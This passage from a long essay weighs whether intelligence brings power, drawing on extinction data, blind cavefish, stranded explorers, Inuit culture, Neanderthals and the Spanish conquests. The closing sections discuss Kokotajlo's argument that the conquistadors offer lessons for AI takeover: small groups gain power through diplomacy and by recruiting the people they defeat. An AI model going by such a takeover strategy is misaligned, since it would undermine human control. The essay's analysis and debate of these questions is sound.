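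Even the adjusted difference is evidence that larger brains helped species survive. Brain size improved the researchers' predictions of which species died out, though body weight mattered more. Dembitzer and colleagues add that slow breeding, which comes with large brains, cannot have been the main danger at the time, since so many large-brained species survived.

### How slow reproduction reverses the result

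Manuela González-Suárez, one of the researchers on the study of 474 mammals, told Inside Science that large brains take a long time to grow and that the energy a mother spends on them is not available for more young. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation* found that litter size was the only trait clearly linked to brain size in the marsupials compared. Slow breeding does little harm while few adults die, but it becomes dangerous when something starts killing animals faster than the survivors can replace them.

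Let *R* be the factor by which a population could multiply in a year if it had plenty of room, and *m* the share of animals that a new threat kills each year. The population can hold its numbers only if *R*(1 − *m*) is at least 1. If a small-brained species can grow by 50 per cent a year and a large-brained one by 10 per cent, the first can replace a yearly loss of up to a third of its animals, but the second only about 9 per cent.

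The table applies these invented figures to two threats. Intelligence does not help against the first, but it lets the large-brained species avoid four-fifths of the deaths from the second.

| New threat | Small-brained species | Large-brained species |
|---|---|---|
| Kills 20% a year, however clever the animal | 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.20, so it persists | 1.1 × 0.80 = 0.88, so it dies out |
| Kills 40% a year, but intelligence avoids four-fifths of the deaths | 1.5 × 0.60 = 0.90, so it dies out | 1.1 × 0.92 = 1.01, so it just persists |

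The brains are the same in both rows, so the reversal comes entirely from the kind of threat. A difference in threats may be why fossil carnivores and modern mammals give opposite results. An animal can learn to avoid a new predator or to find water in a drought, but learning can't help a monkey whose forest has become a field. Abelson thinks humans have completely changed the conditions that decide which species die out.

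The explanation fits the Ice Age less well, because human hunters probably caused some of those extinctions too. Animals may have learned to avoid spears more easily than guns and ploughs. The living species may also be a biased sample. Many large, small-brained mammals are already extinct, so today's lists of endangered animals leave out species that may have died out because their brains were small. Both explanations could be partly right, and current evidence does not distinguish between them.

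A species' intelligence may also threaten other species. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) studied fossils from the past four million years and found that large carnivores died out faster as the brains of humans' ancestors grew. The early humans may have been stealing the carnivores' kills or taking their prey, which would be a form of dominance. But extinctions also followed changes in vegetation, and two things that increase over millions of years can easily appear connected when they are not.

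### Blind cavefish and Wells's sunlit valley

The Mexican tetra is a small fish with a river form and a cave form. The cave form has lost its eyes, though the two can still interbreed. It is the closest animal parallel to Wells's villagers in this debate, and it shows that an ability that uses a lot of energy can disappear when it no longer brings any benefit.

Eyes use energy, and so does the part of the brain that processes what they see. In 2015 Damian Moran and colleagues estimated that vision uses 15 per cent of resting energy in a river fish weighing one gram and 5 per cent in one weighing 8.5 grams. In total darkness vision has no benefit, so *b* is zero and any positive *c* exceeds it. A young cavefish without eyes could use the energy it saves to grow.

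Cavefish save energy by losing their daily metabolic rhythm as well as their eyes. An earlier paper, *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014), found that river fish use more oxygen during what would be daytime, even when kept in the dark, and that cavefish do not. Losing this rhythm saves cavefish 27 per cent of their energy, compared with river fish under normal light and dark. People sometimes mistakenly quote this figure as the energy saved by losing eyes.

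Biologists still disagree about whether the eyes disappeared because losing them saved energy. Darwin thought eyes could hardly harm a cave animal and attributed their loss to disuse. In the modern version of his idea, mutations that damage the eyes are no longer a handicap in the dark, so they accumulate by chance over many generations. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* reports some experimental support for the energy explanation but notes that few researchers have checked whether food is short in these caves. Charles Breder, who knew the caves well, doubted that it was, although conditions may have been harsher when the fish first moved in.

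The South American electric fish *Eigenmannia* is a good case against the idea that cave animals lose their eyes to save energy. It senses its surroundings by producing an electric field, which can take up to a quarter of its energy. The cave form has reduced eyes but produces stronger fields, on average, than its surface relatives. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* argues that a fish able to use so much energy on its field was probably not under strong pressure to save energy by reducing its eyes.

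A third explanation is that cavefish lost their eyes as their other senses improved. Mexican cavefish have more taste buds and larger smell centres in the brain than river fish, and some of the genes that build these features may also shrink the eyes. Cavefish also catch prey in the dark better than river fish do. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, tested whether smaller eyes explain this by crossing the two forms to produce young fish with eyes of many sizes. Those with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark, so small eyes do not explain the cavefish's advantage.

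The newest work supports a mixture of causes. *Brain Transcriptomics Reveals Molecular Mechanisms of Cave Adaptation in Triplophysa Loaches*, published in December 2025, examined gene activity in the brain of a blind Chinese cave fish. Genes for vision were less active than in its sighted relatives, and genes for smell were more active. The researchers attribute the first change partly to mutations that no longer mattered, and the second to selection for finding food by smell. The study is unlikely to settle the debate, because gene activity in living fish is only indirect evidence of what happened to their ancestors.

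In all these explanations, the cavefish lost their eyes because there was nothing to see. But Wells's valley has sunlight, and Nuñez can watch a man walking on a distant path. The villagers went blind from a disease, and fourteen generations would be a very short time for natural selection to remove eyes. They had enough to eat, so the energy needed for sight would hardly have mattered, and any child born with sight could have found strayed llamas or noticed a rockfall.

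Sight is of little use to Nuñez mainly because of the villagers' habits and beliefs, which they could change, whereas cavefish cannot bring light into a cave. The greatest disadvantage of his eyes is that his neighbours want to cut them out, a threat no fish faces.

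## Stranded explorers and the knowledge that kept local people alive

Species differ in breeding rates, diets and senses as well as brains, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence. Explorers who ran out of supplies where local people lived comfortably make a simpler comparison, because there is no good reason to think either group was more intelligent. The local people had the advantage of *cumulative culture*, knowledge built up over generations that no single person could have worked out alone.

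### Burke and Wills on Cooper's Creek

In August 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke led a large expedition out of Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. He left a party at a depot on Cooper's Creek, in the dry interior, and went on with three others, including the navigator William John Wills and a young former soldier, John King. They got close to the northern coast and turned back. One man died on the return journey. The other three reached the depot on 21 April 1861, but the party there had left earlier that day.

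The three tried to reach an outpost in South Australia but could not find water away from the creek, and their last two camels failed. The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave them fish and a kind of bread made from nardoo, a small fern with hard, seed-like spore cases. On 6 May, Wills wrote in *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide* that he supposed they would have to live for a few months as the local people did.

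Burke, Wills and King were capable men, but they did not know how to find nardoo, a common local food they had already eaten, and their search took a week. On 10 May Wills looked for it and could not find "a single tree of it"; nardoo grows close to the ground. Burke and King went twice to ask the Yandruwandha about it, but the camps had moved. On 17 May King noticed a flat covered with it, and Wills thought they could now support themselves for as long as they had to wait.

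For three more weeks they also had help. On 3 June a man called Pitchery fed Wills a pile of fish, some nardoo cake and a bowl of raw nardoo flour in water. Wills went back the next day to see whether he could live with the Yandruwandha and learn their ways. But when all three explorers went to join them on 7 June, the camp was empty.

After that they lived almost entirely on nardoo. Wills recorded that by 20 June they were eating four to five pounds of it a day between them, and that it passed through him almost unchanged. At the end of June, Burke and King left him with some food and water and went to look for the Yandruwandha. Burke died on the way, and Wills was dead when King got back. King then followed footprints in the sand to the people who had made them. According to his narrative, reproduced in the online archive Burke & Wills Web, they cooked the birds he had shot and gave him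 a place to sleep. They later tried to drive him off, but he stayed, and the women gave him nardoo every day. A relief party found him alive in September.

### What killed them

Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down thiamine, or vitamin B1. A lack of thiamine causes beriberi, which weakens the legs and can cause heart failure. Friends of the ANBG's *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* gives beriberi as the probable cause of death, and says that the way the Yandruwandha prepared the plant partly neutralises the enzyme. Accounts differ on which step does this. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* names soaking in water, while others stress roasting before grinding. The bowl that Pitchery gave Wills suggests the Yandruwandha did not always cook the flour.

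The explorers copied the pounding and cleaning, which they could see were necessary, but they could not have known why any further step mattered. Chemists did not isolate thiamine until the 1920s. The Yandruwandha did not know the chemistry either, but they didn't need to, because each generation could learn the whole procedure from the last.

Not everyone blames the enzyme. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* attributes the deaths to malnutrition made worse by beriberi. Phoenix (2017), who walked the expedition's route for his thesis, *More like a picnic party*, denies that nardoo "poisoned" the men. In his last letter to his father, *Cooper's Creek, 27 June 1861*, Wills blamed a lack of nourishment in their food, and he wrote in his diary that he missed fat and sugar most. His weak legs fit beriberi, but his good appetite and slow pulse of 48 beats a minute fit plain starvation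 better, since a shortage of thiamine usually takes away the appetite. The men had also come back from the north exhausted after months on short rations, so both causes probably contributed.

If beriberi killed the explorers, they may have died because they missed one step in preparing nardoo. If they starved, they lacked much more, including the skill to catch fish in quantity and the varied diet that the Yandruwandha ate with nardoo. The Yandruwandha had both kinds of knowledge, so the case for the value of local knowledge holds whether or not the enzyme caused the deaths.

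The explorers did not have to invent any of this, because people who knew it lived a few miles away. Like Nuñez when he was hungry outside the wall, they depended on people who could manage without them, and they handled the relationship badly. In his account on Burke & Wills Web, King fired a revolver over the heads of some men who had tried to take things. When the men returned with fish, Burke feared an attack, knocked some of the fish from their hands and had King fire again. State Library Victoria attributes Burke's behaviour to his dislike of relying on people he thought inferior. Phoenix explains the hostility by the ordinary beliefs and standards of both sides.

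Edwin Welch, who was with the relief party, thought the Yandruwandha disappeared because of the shots. The diary makes this less certain. King said he fired while Wills was away at the depot, but on 6 June, after that trip, Wills found his companions well supplied with fish from the Yandruwandha. The Yandruwandha had also moved camp in mid-May, before any shooting. They may have just moved on again, and by then the explorers were too weak to follow.

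### Franklin and the Inuit

Sir John Franklin's expedition sailed from Britain in 1845 with two ships and three years' food to find a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Yet Boyd writes in *Culture* that the Central Inuit have raised children in that region for at least 700 years.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe what the Inuit had to know. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter finds one of its breathing holes in snow-covered ice, where the snow muffles his steps. He opens the hole, smells it to check that the seal still uses it, and feels the shape of the space below with a curved piece of antler. Then he covers most of the hole, ties a bit of down over the gap and waits, sometimes for hours, until the down moves. His harpoon's head comes off in the seal but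 stays tied to a line. He also needs clothes warm enough to stand still in at −30 °C, and a lamp that burns seal fat, because there are no trees for firewood.

Franklin's men had two years to work this out and failed. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, one of the Central Inuit peoples, and learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs. He went on to complete the passage.

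The contrast is imperfect because the groups also differed in size. Amundsen had only six men with him, and the Netsilik lived in small groups, so 129 sailors in one place might have gone hungry even with good teachers. A second kind of case, in which local people lose their own knowledge, avoids this problem. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears and badly needed them, but could not make them again for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. The Polar Inuit were used to living in the Arctic, and there is no reason to think they had become less intelligent.

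Boyd, Richerson and Henrich conclude that people can live in so many habitats mainly because they learn from one another, and that individual reasoning would not be enough. They add that people often do not understand why their practices work. In Fiji, for example, food taboos keep pregnant women from eating fish that may be toxic, but the women give quite different reasons for following the taboos.

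This is strong evidence that ordinary human intelligence, without the right knowledge, can fail in a harsh place. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a large gap in intelligence, because there was no such gap between Wills and Pitchery. In the terms of *P(g, x)*, *g* is near zero in these cases, so they show how much *x* matters. Someone far cleverer than Wills might have noticed and copied everything the Yandruwandha did with the flour, and might have stopped Burke from knocking the fish out of their hands.

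### Children and apes

If people depend on learning from others, they should be unusually good at it from an early age. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests involved the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as its container moved, while others involved other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

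| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children led only on the social tests, and the chimpanzees were much better with the stick. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of test.

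However, the children beat the apes on three of the four tests of cause and effect, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Using human testers may also have given the children an advantage, although earlier studies gave no sign of this. The children were only two years old, and adults reason about the physical world far better than any chimpanzee. The researchers expect the adults' advantage to come mostly from years of learning from others, but their experiment could not test this.

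Learning quickly from others is part of intelligence too, so the children's lead on the social tests still shows greater intelligence. It suggests that much of the human advantage at that age is in learning from people.

### Pinker's cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much bigger part in *The cognitive niche* (2010). He starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats is part of another living thing that has evolved defences. Predators and prey normally improve their weapons and defences over many generations, but humans can think of a trap or a way to remove a plant's poison within a lifetime, and their prey can respond only at the speed of evolution. Pinker points to the large animals thought to have died out when prehistoric people first arrived in new places.

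In his theory, causal reasoning, cooperation with non-relatives and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Unlike a fish, knowledge of how to fish stays with the person who gives it away. People therefore lose little by sharing knowledge and can gain by trading it, which rewards those who cooperate. Human ancestors were well placed to evolve these abilities because they already had grasping hands, walked upright, lived in groups and ate some meat.

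Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters could tell from the insects around a burrow that it was in use. They smoked it and sealed the other exits, then dug several holes in the wrong places. One man then pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They marked where they heard it and dug straight down to the armadillo. Some of this was tradition, but Pinker thinks the hunters improvised part of it.

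He accepts that inherited knowledge matters and, like Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, credits the Inuit's success in the far north mostly to parkas, kayaks and harpoons. But he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role, because people can reason their way to good ideas and then pass them on. A defender can add that only an intelligent species could accumulate such knowledge, since someone has to notice that one harpoon works better than another, and pupils have to follow a procedure with many steps.

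Boyd and colleagues reply that sharing ideas does not automatically help a population. Suppose that working out the right behaviour brings a benefit *B* and costs *C* in effort. An imitator avoids the cost, but gets the benefit only with probability *q*, the chance that what he copies still suits the conditions. While imitators are rare, *q* is close to 1, so imitation pays and spreads. Then more people copy others who were themselves copying, their information goes out of date, and *q* falls. Imitation stops spreading when

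*qB* = *B* − *C*

If *B* is 10 and *C* is 4, this happens at *q* = 0.6. Everyone then gains 6 on average, the same as if nobody imitated.

Culture improves on this result only if copying also helps the population produce better information. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can copy a fairly good bow and make small changes to it, which are more likely to help than large ones. Or they can copy the best hunter without knowing which of his habits matter.

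One of Boyd and colleagues' examples supports both sides. In 1824 a Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, wanted to steady his kayak so he could shoot from it. He tried trailing a line, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, but the plate worked poorly. Younger hunters made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they worked well. Others improved the design over the next 50 years. Nobody intended the crucial move below the waterline as an improvement, but Reimer had identified the problem and tested two solutions, which is the kind of reasoning Pinker describes.

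The claim that accumulation requires intelligence is largely right, and the other side partly accepts it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes the ape that humans evolved from as already highly intelligent. How much intelligence accumulation requires is less clear. In 2011 Boyd and colleagues saw no convincing case of animals accumulating skills that an individual could not learn alone. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees learned from trained bees to open a two-step puzzle box that none had managed to open unaided, though this is a single skill and far simpler than making a harpoon.

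### Were humans ever no more powerful than chimpanzees?

People who expect a superintelligent machine to be overwhelmingly powerful often argue that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. The writer David Chapman replies that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He argues that the technologies that gave humans their advantage began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution and without any rise in inborn intelligence.

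His dates are wrong. According to Boyd and colleagues, people left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Chimpanzees have never lived outside tropical Africa. The Ice Age extinctions, to which human hunters probably contributed, began long before anyone farmed. Wooden spears found with butchered horses at Schöningen in Germany are at least about 200,000 years old, and chimpanzees don't hunt anything as large as a horse.

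A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. About four-fifths of our species' history came before that expansion out of Africa. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich also write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than things made by animals that do not learn culturally. But complexity is a poor measure of power, since a spear is a deadly weapon despite being much simpler than a bird's nest. Humans also may not have outnumbered chimpanzees for much of this time. Herrmann and colleagues note that apes vary more genetically than people do, and geneticists usually take low variation as a sign of a small past population.

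Chapman's more important point holds whatever the dates. The human brain was about its present size long before farming, writing or steam engines, so the enormous growth in power since then must have come mostly from accumulated knowledge and larger, better organised populations. This counts against using a gap in power to measure a gap in intelligence. High intelligence still seems to have been necessary for that growth, since chimpanzees had just as long and developed none of these things, but for a very long time it seems not to have been enough. The case of an AI system trained on human writing is different because it starts with much of the accumulated knowledge.

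### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, made tools, controlled fire and hunted big animals. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years, through repeated ice ages, and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Their disappearance suggests that a large brain isn't enough to keep a lineage going.

Similar brain size does not prove equal intelligence. Neanderthal skulls are longer and lower than ours, and some researchers think more of the Neanderthal brain served vision and control of a heavier body. We cannot test Neanderthals' intelligence, so modern humans may have been cleverer, but we cannot conclude this from the fact that they outlasted the Neanderthals.

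Small populations could explain the Neanderthals' extinction without any difference in intelligence. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people with no modern humans present. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest populations. When they added the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population and chance swings in births, deaths and the ratio of men to women, populations of every size could die out within 10,000 years. The simulation shows that small numbers could have been enough to cause the extinction, but it doesn't prove that they were the cause.

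Ancient DNA shows that at least some late Neanderthals did live in small, isolated groups. In 2024 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described a man from the Rhône valley in France, nicknamed Thorin, who lived between about 50,000 and 42,000 years ago. His parents' genes were unusually alike, a sign of a small community. His lineage had apparently not mixed with other known Neanderthals for some 50,000 years, although some of them lived fairly close by. Groups this isolated would have had few people to learn from, and might have lost skills as the Polar Inuit did. The loss of skills is a guess, because most of what Neanderthals knew left no trace.

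Early modern humans in Europe were sometimes no safer. Also in 2024, Arev Sümer and colleagues published genomes of people who lived about 45,000 years ago in what are now Germany and the Czech Republic. Their population numbered perhaps a few hundred and left no living descendants. Our species survived because it had populations elsewhere to replace those that died out.

Small numbers do not explain why the Neanderthals died out when they did, however. They had probably been few for a very long time, and they vanished within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Competition for food and land is therefore still a strong candidate, and changes in climate may have made it worse. Modern humans could have prevailed because they were more numerous and had wider contacts between groups, without being any more intelligent. The Neanderthals did not completely fail to leave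 descendants, because they had children with modern humans. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

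## Castaways and conquerors in the Americas

The closest real parallels to Nuñez are two Spaniards, Gerónimo de Aguilar and Gonzalo Guerrero, who reached Yucatán as castaways in about 1511. Like him, they arrived by accident among a settled people, had no way home and depended on their hosts for food. Aguilar lived among the Maya for about eight years and left as a valuable man. Guerrero, if the stories about him are true, became a war captain.

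### Aguilar and Guerrero

The Franciscan Diego de Landa, later bishop of Yucatán, wrote one of the fuller early accounts in about 1566. According to its English translation, *Yucatan Before and After the Conquest* (1937), the men were sailing from Darién, in what is now Panama, to Santo Domingo when their ship ran aground on shoals on the way to Jamaica. The survivors drifted to Yucatán in a small boat. Landa writes that a cruel lord sacrificed the captain and four others and kept the rest to fatten them. He adds that they escaped to a kinder lord, but all except two died of illness under him.

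Most accounts say Aguilar remained a servant or slave until 1519, when Hernán Cortés stopped at the island of Cozumel and sent for him. Guerrero had learned the language and moved south to Chetumal, where the local lord, Nachan Can, put him in charge of warfare. According to Landa, he taught the lord's men to build forts, won battles against their neighbours and married a woman of high rank. He also tattooed his body, grew his hair and cut his ears to wear earrings, as Maya men did.

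If Landa is right, Guerrero won his hosts' trust by learning to live as they did, which Nuñez refused to do. He also knew how Spaniards fought and fortified, which made him useful to Nachan Can, who had enemies, whereas Wells's villagers needed nothing that sight could give them. But Guerrero commanded only because Nachan Can let him, and he never ruled Chetumal. He was useful for knowledge he brought from his old life, and no source says that he was cleverer than the Maya.

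Aguilar had learned Maya during his years in Yucatán. Soon after he joined Cortés, a defeated people on the Gulf coast gave Cortés a group of enslaved women. One of them, Malintzin, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Through her and Aguilar, Cortés could bargain with almost anyone in central Mexico.

### How much of Guerrero's story is true

The evidence for Guerrero's career is poor. The literary scholar Rolena Adorno (1996), in *La estatua de Gonzalo Guerrero en Akumal*, finds no fully reliable direct source for his life. Nearly everything comes from later reports by other people of what Aguilar told Cortés in 1519. A letter from Cortés's party that year says only that the other castaways were scattered and too hard to collect. The famous scene in which Guerrero tells Aguilar that he has a wife, three fine children and a tattooed face comes from the soldier Bernal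 Díaz, who wrote decades later. Three other sources indicate that the two men did not meet then.

Even his name is doubtful. The first document to mention him is a questionnaire that Cortés prepared for his own defence in an official inquiry. Gámiz Vidiella (2014), in *Historias de la conquista del Mayab*, dates it to 1529, while Adorno dates it to 1534. In the questionnaire, Cortés calls the man "Morales" and says he would not come because he had pierced ears, was painted like an Indian and had a Maya wife and children. The surname Guerrero, which means "warrior", first appears in a history published in 1552.

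In a letter of 1536, a Spanish official in Honduras reported that a gunshot had killed a tattooed Spaniard called Gonzalo Aroça, who had come to Honduras from Yucatán with fifty canoes to fight the Spaniards. Historians usually assume that this was Gonzalo Guerrero, but Gámiz Vidiella points out that the historian who first cited the letter simply changed the surname.

Spanish writers also had a motive to exaggerate his importance, since it was less embarrassing to lose to a Spanish traitor than to the Maya. The chronicler Oviedo blamed a sailor named Gonzalo for the failure of the first Spanish attempt to conquer Yucatán, in 1528. According to Oviedo, Gonzalo persuaded each of two Spanish parties that the other was dead, so both withdrew. Bernal Díaz even credits him with an attack on Spaniards in 1517, but Adorno thinks this improbable because the attack happened so far from Chetumal, so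 the Maya could evidently defeat Spaniards without him.

Two sets of Guerrero's supposed memoirs have appeared since the 1970s, and they contradict each other. Gámiz Vidiella studied the manuscript of one and judged it a forgery, partly because it mixes forms of the letter *s* that were not used together in the eighteenth century, when a friar supposedly copied it.

The shipwreck story may be wrong too. In La Jornada Maya (2024), the historian Iván Vallado redates the wreck to 1512 and rejects the cannibal feast. Another party of castaways had found planks in Cuba and guessed that people there had eaten the missing men. The chronicler Peter Martyr printed this in Spain, and when Aguilar turned up alive, Martyr changed the feast's location to Yucatán instead of dropping the story. Vallado also doubts that either man was a slave. He thinks they stayed because they had no ship and did not know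 where they were.

Cortés's questionnaire supports Vallado on one point, since according to it none of the castaways would have lived without the Maya's help. It also records that eight or nine men reached Yucatán and all but two died. This is fairly good evidence that a stranger can survive by adopting local ways, though most of these men did not survive. The evidence that Guerrero rose to command is much weaker.

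### Cortés and Pizarro

Wells mocked the confidence of colonisers, but some of them won power over societies far larger than their own parties. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few small cannon. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, may have had 200,000 inhabitants, and its rulers took tribute from an empire of millions.

Cortés fought the soldiers of Tlaxcala, an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs, then allied with them and marched to the Aztec capital with several thousand of their men. The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let them in, and Cortés soon took him prisoner and tried to govern through him. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rebelled and drove the Spaniards out, killing several hundred of them. The Spaniards still had their steel and horses, but these were of little use on a narrow causeway at night.

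Smallpox reached the city later that year and killed a great many people, including Moctezuma's successor. Cortés came back in 1521 with perhaps 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies and cut off the city's food and water. He took it after a siege of 75 days by his count, or 93 by Bernal Díaz's.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. The emperor had died a few years earlier, perhaps in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards, and two of his sons had fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, was camped with a large army near the town of Cajamarca. Pizarro invited him to a meeting and hid 168 men in the buildings around the main square. Atahualpa arrived with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards charged, killed a great many of them and captured Atahualpa without losing a man.

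They collected an enormous ransom, executed Atahualpa the next year and marched on Cuzco, the Inca capital. The losing side in the civil war helped them, as did peoples who resented Inca rule. Pizarro held power only until 1541, when supporters of a Spanish rival killed him in his own house.

Most of the figures for these events come from the winners, who wanted rewards from the Spanish crown and had reason to exaggerate the size of enemy armies. Gardiner adds in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and its victims as childlike. Their claims that they easily outwitted local rulers therefore need as much caution as their numbers.

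### Kokotajlo's argument

In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argues that small groups have taken over large societies with advantages far short of godlike. He thinks these conquests refute the common view that a party starting with few resources can take over only if it first becomes stronger than everyone else combined, which would require almost godlike abilities. People had used that view to dismiss the idea of a takeover by AI.

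Kokotajlo points out that the conquistadors' guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Their armour helped a great deal, but many Spaniards swapped metal for Aztec quilted cloth, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Many died in battle, and the whole force was nearly destroyed several times. Kokotajlo says that from a list of their equipment alone, he would have expected them to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, yet they defeated empires about ten thousand times bigger.

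Kokotajlo explains the difference by describing conquest as largely diplomatic. People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so a conqueror has to beat his rivals in battle and become the obvious person to gather around. He does not have to fight them all at once. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and a defeated enemy can become an ally. Kokotajlo says native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army even before the Aztecs fell.

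An example with invented figures shows why this might work. Suppose an army starts with 500 men and doubles in size with each success. Seven successes in a row would bring it to 64,000. An army with an 80 per cent chance of success each time would complete the run about 21 per cent of the time, while a slightly better army, with a 95 per cent chance each time, would do so about 70 per cent of the time. In this example, a modest advantage grows into a very large one because winners recruit the people they defeat, but many attempts still fail.

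Kokotajlo guesses that the Spaniards won because they had more experience as well as better equipment. They had already invaded the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while Atahualpa had never dealt with people from across an ocean. Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone would have been enough. If Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them thoroughly and gone home, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He also doesn't think that one small part of Europe happened to produce several exceptionally talented commanders at once.

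The test is ingenious, but it doesn't isolate experience, because five hundred Tlaxcalans with Spanish swords would have lacked other Spanish advantages besides practice in first contacts. Their neighbours already knew them and had old quarrels with them, whereas the Spaniards arrived without local enemies. The Tlaxcalans also couldn't have sent to the Caribbean for more men, horses and gunpowder.

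### Allies, disease and failed expeditions

Historians object most strongly to the picture of a few hundred Europeans defeating an empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that Cortés was not especially exceptional, since seizing a ruler, finding interpreters and recruiting local allies were routine Spanish methods by then. He attributes the conquest mainly to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk, who cites Restall's book, adds that native peoples were looking for allies against their strongest neighbours, and that the Spaniards long governed through local nobles and existing tribute systems.

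For Tlaxcala, the war of 1521 was a chance to destroy an old enemy with foreign help. If 98 per cent of the army was native, there were 49 native allies for each Spaniard. Assuming that fighting strength simply adds up, each Spaniard would have had to be worth 49 allies for the Spaniards to contribute half of the army's strength. Kokotajlo can accept most of this, because recruiting allies is central to his own account. But his comparison of sizes is misleading, because the 500 Spaniards did not defeat an empire by themselves.

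His better reply is that the Spaniards ended up ruling an alliance in which they were a tiny minority, which does need explaining. Clever diplomacy may be part of the explanation, but so is the arrival of more Spaniards. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an expedition much larger than Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its men. After the conquest, settlers kept arriving while epidemics kept killing his former allies, so the balance shifted further toward the Spaniards each decade.

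Historians have to assess the importance of allies separately for each conquest. Sullivan (2024), in *Apoyo de indígenas foráneos en la conquista española de Yucatán*, accepts that allies were crucial at Tenochtitlan but re-examines recent claims that allies from central Mexico and elsewhere played a similar role in Yucatán.

The other main objection, which some of Kokotajlo's critics base on the work of historians such as Alfred Crosby, is that disease was the main cause of the conquests and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease removed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, the Spaniards would still have beaten an opponent a thousand times their size. One commenter answered that a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people may have lost far more than nine-tenths of its power, because nobody is left who can give orders and have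 them obeyed.

Both sides of that exchange use the wrong figure for the conquest itself. A population loss of around 90 per cent is a common estimate for Mexico over the following century, after several epidemics. Tenochtitlan had been through only one by the siege of 1521, and it may have killed a quarter or more of the city's people. The disease also killed many of Cortés's allies. It probably hurt the Aztecs most by killing rulers and commanders in the middle of a war. In Peru, if an epidemic did kill the old emperor, its main effect may have been the civil war that followed.

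Kokotajlo also replied that disease cannot explain a third case, the conquests of the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. In the years up to 1513, Albuquerque captured major ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Europeans, from people who had been exposed to the same diseases as the Portuguese. This is a fair point about ports, which Albuquerque could bombard from the sea and escape by sea if an attack went badly, though he still failed to take Aden. But Europeans did not conquer any large inland empire in Asia or Africa at that time, although they had better ships and guns there than Cortés had in Mexico. This suggests that disease mattered a good deal in the Americas.

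For a while, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that limit after reading three long histories. The limit was sensible, though. Peru had just been through a civil war, and Mexico had an epidemic and a powerful coalition ready to fight the Aztecs, so neither case shows what a few hundred men could have done to a healthy, united empire.

Asked about failed expeditions after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that there were no other big empires there to conquer. But Yucatán had plenty of towns and fields, and it resisted for much longer than Mexico did. Francisco de Montejo arrived in 1527 with more than 250 men and left the next year. Later expeditions failed too, and Spaniards did not control the north of the peninsula until the 1540s. The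 last independent Maya kingdom in the region fell in 1697.

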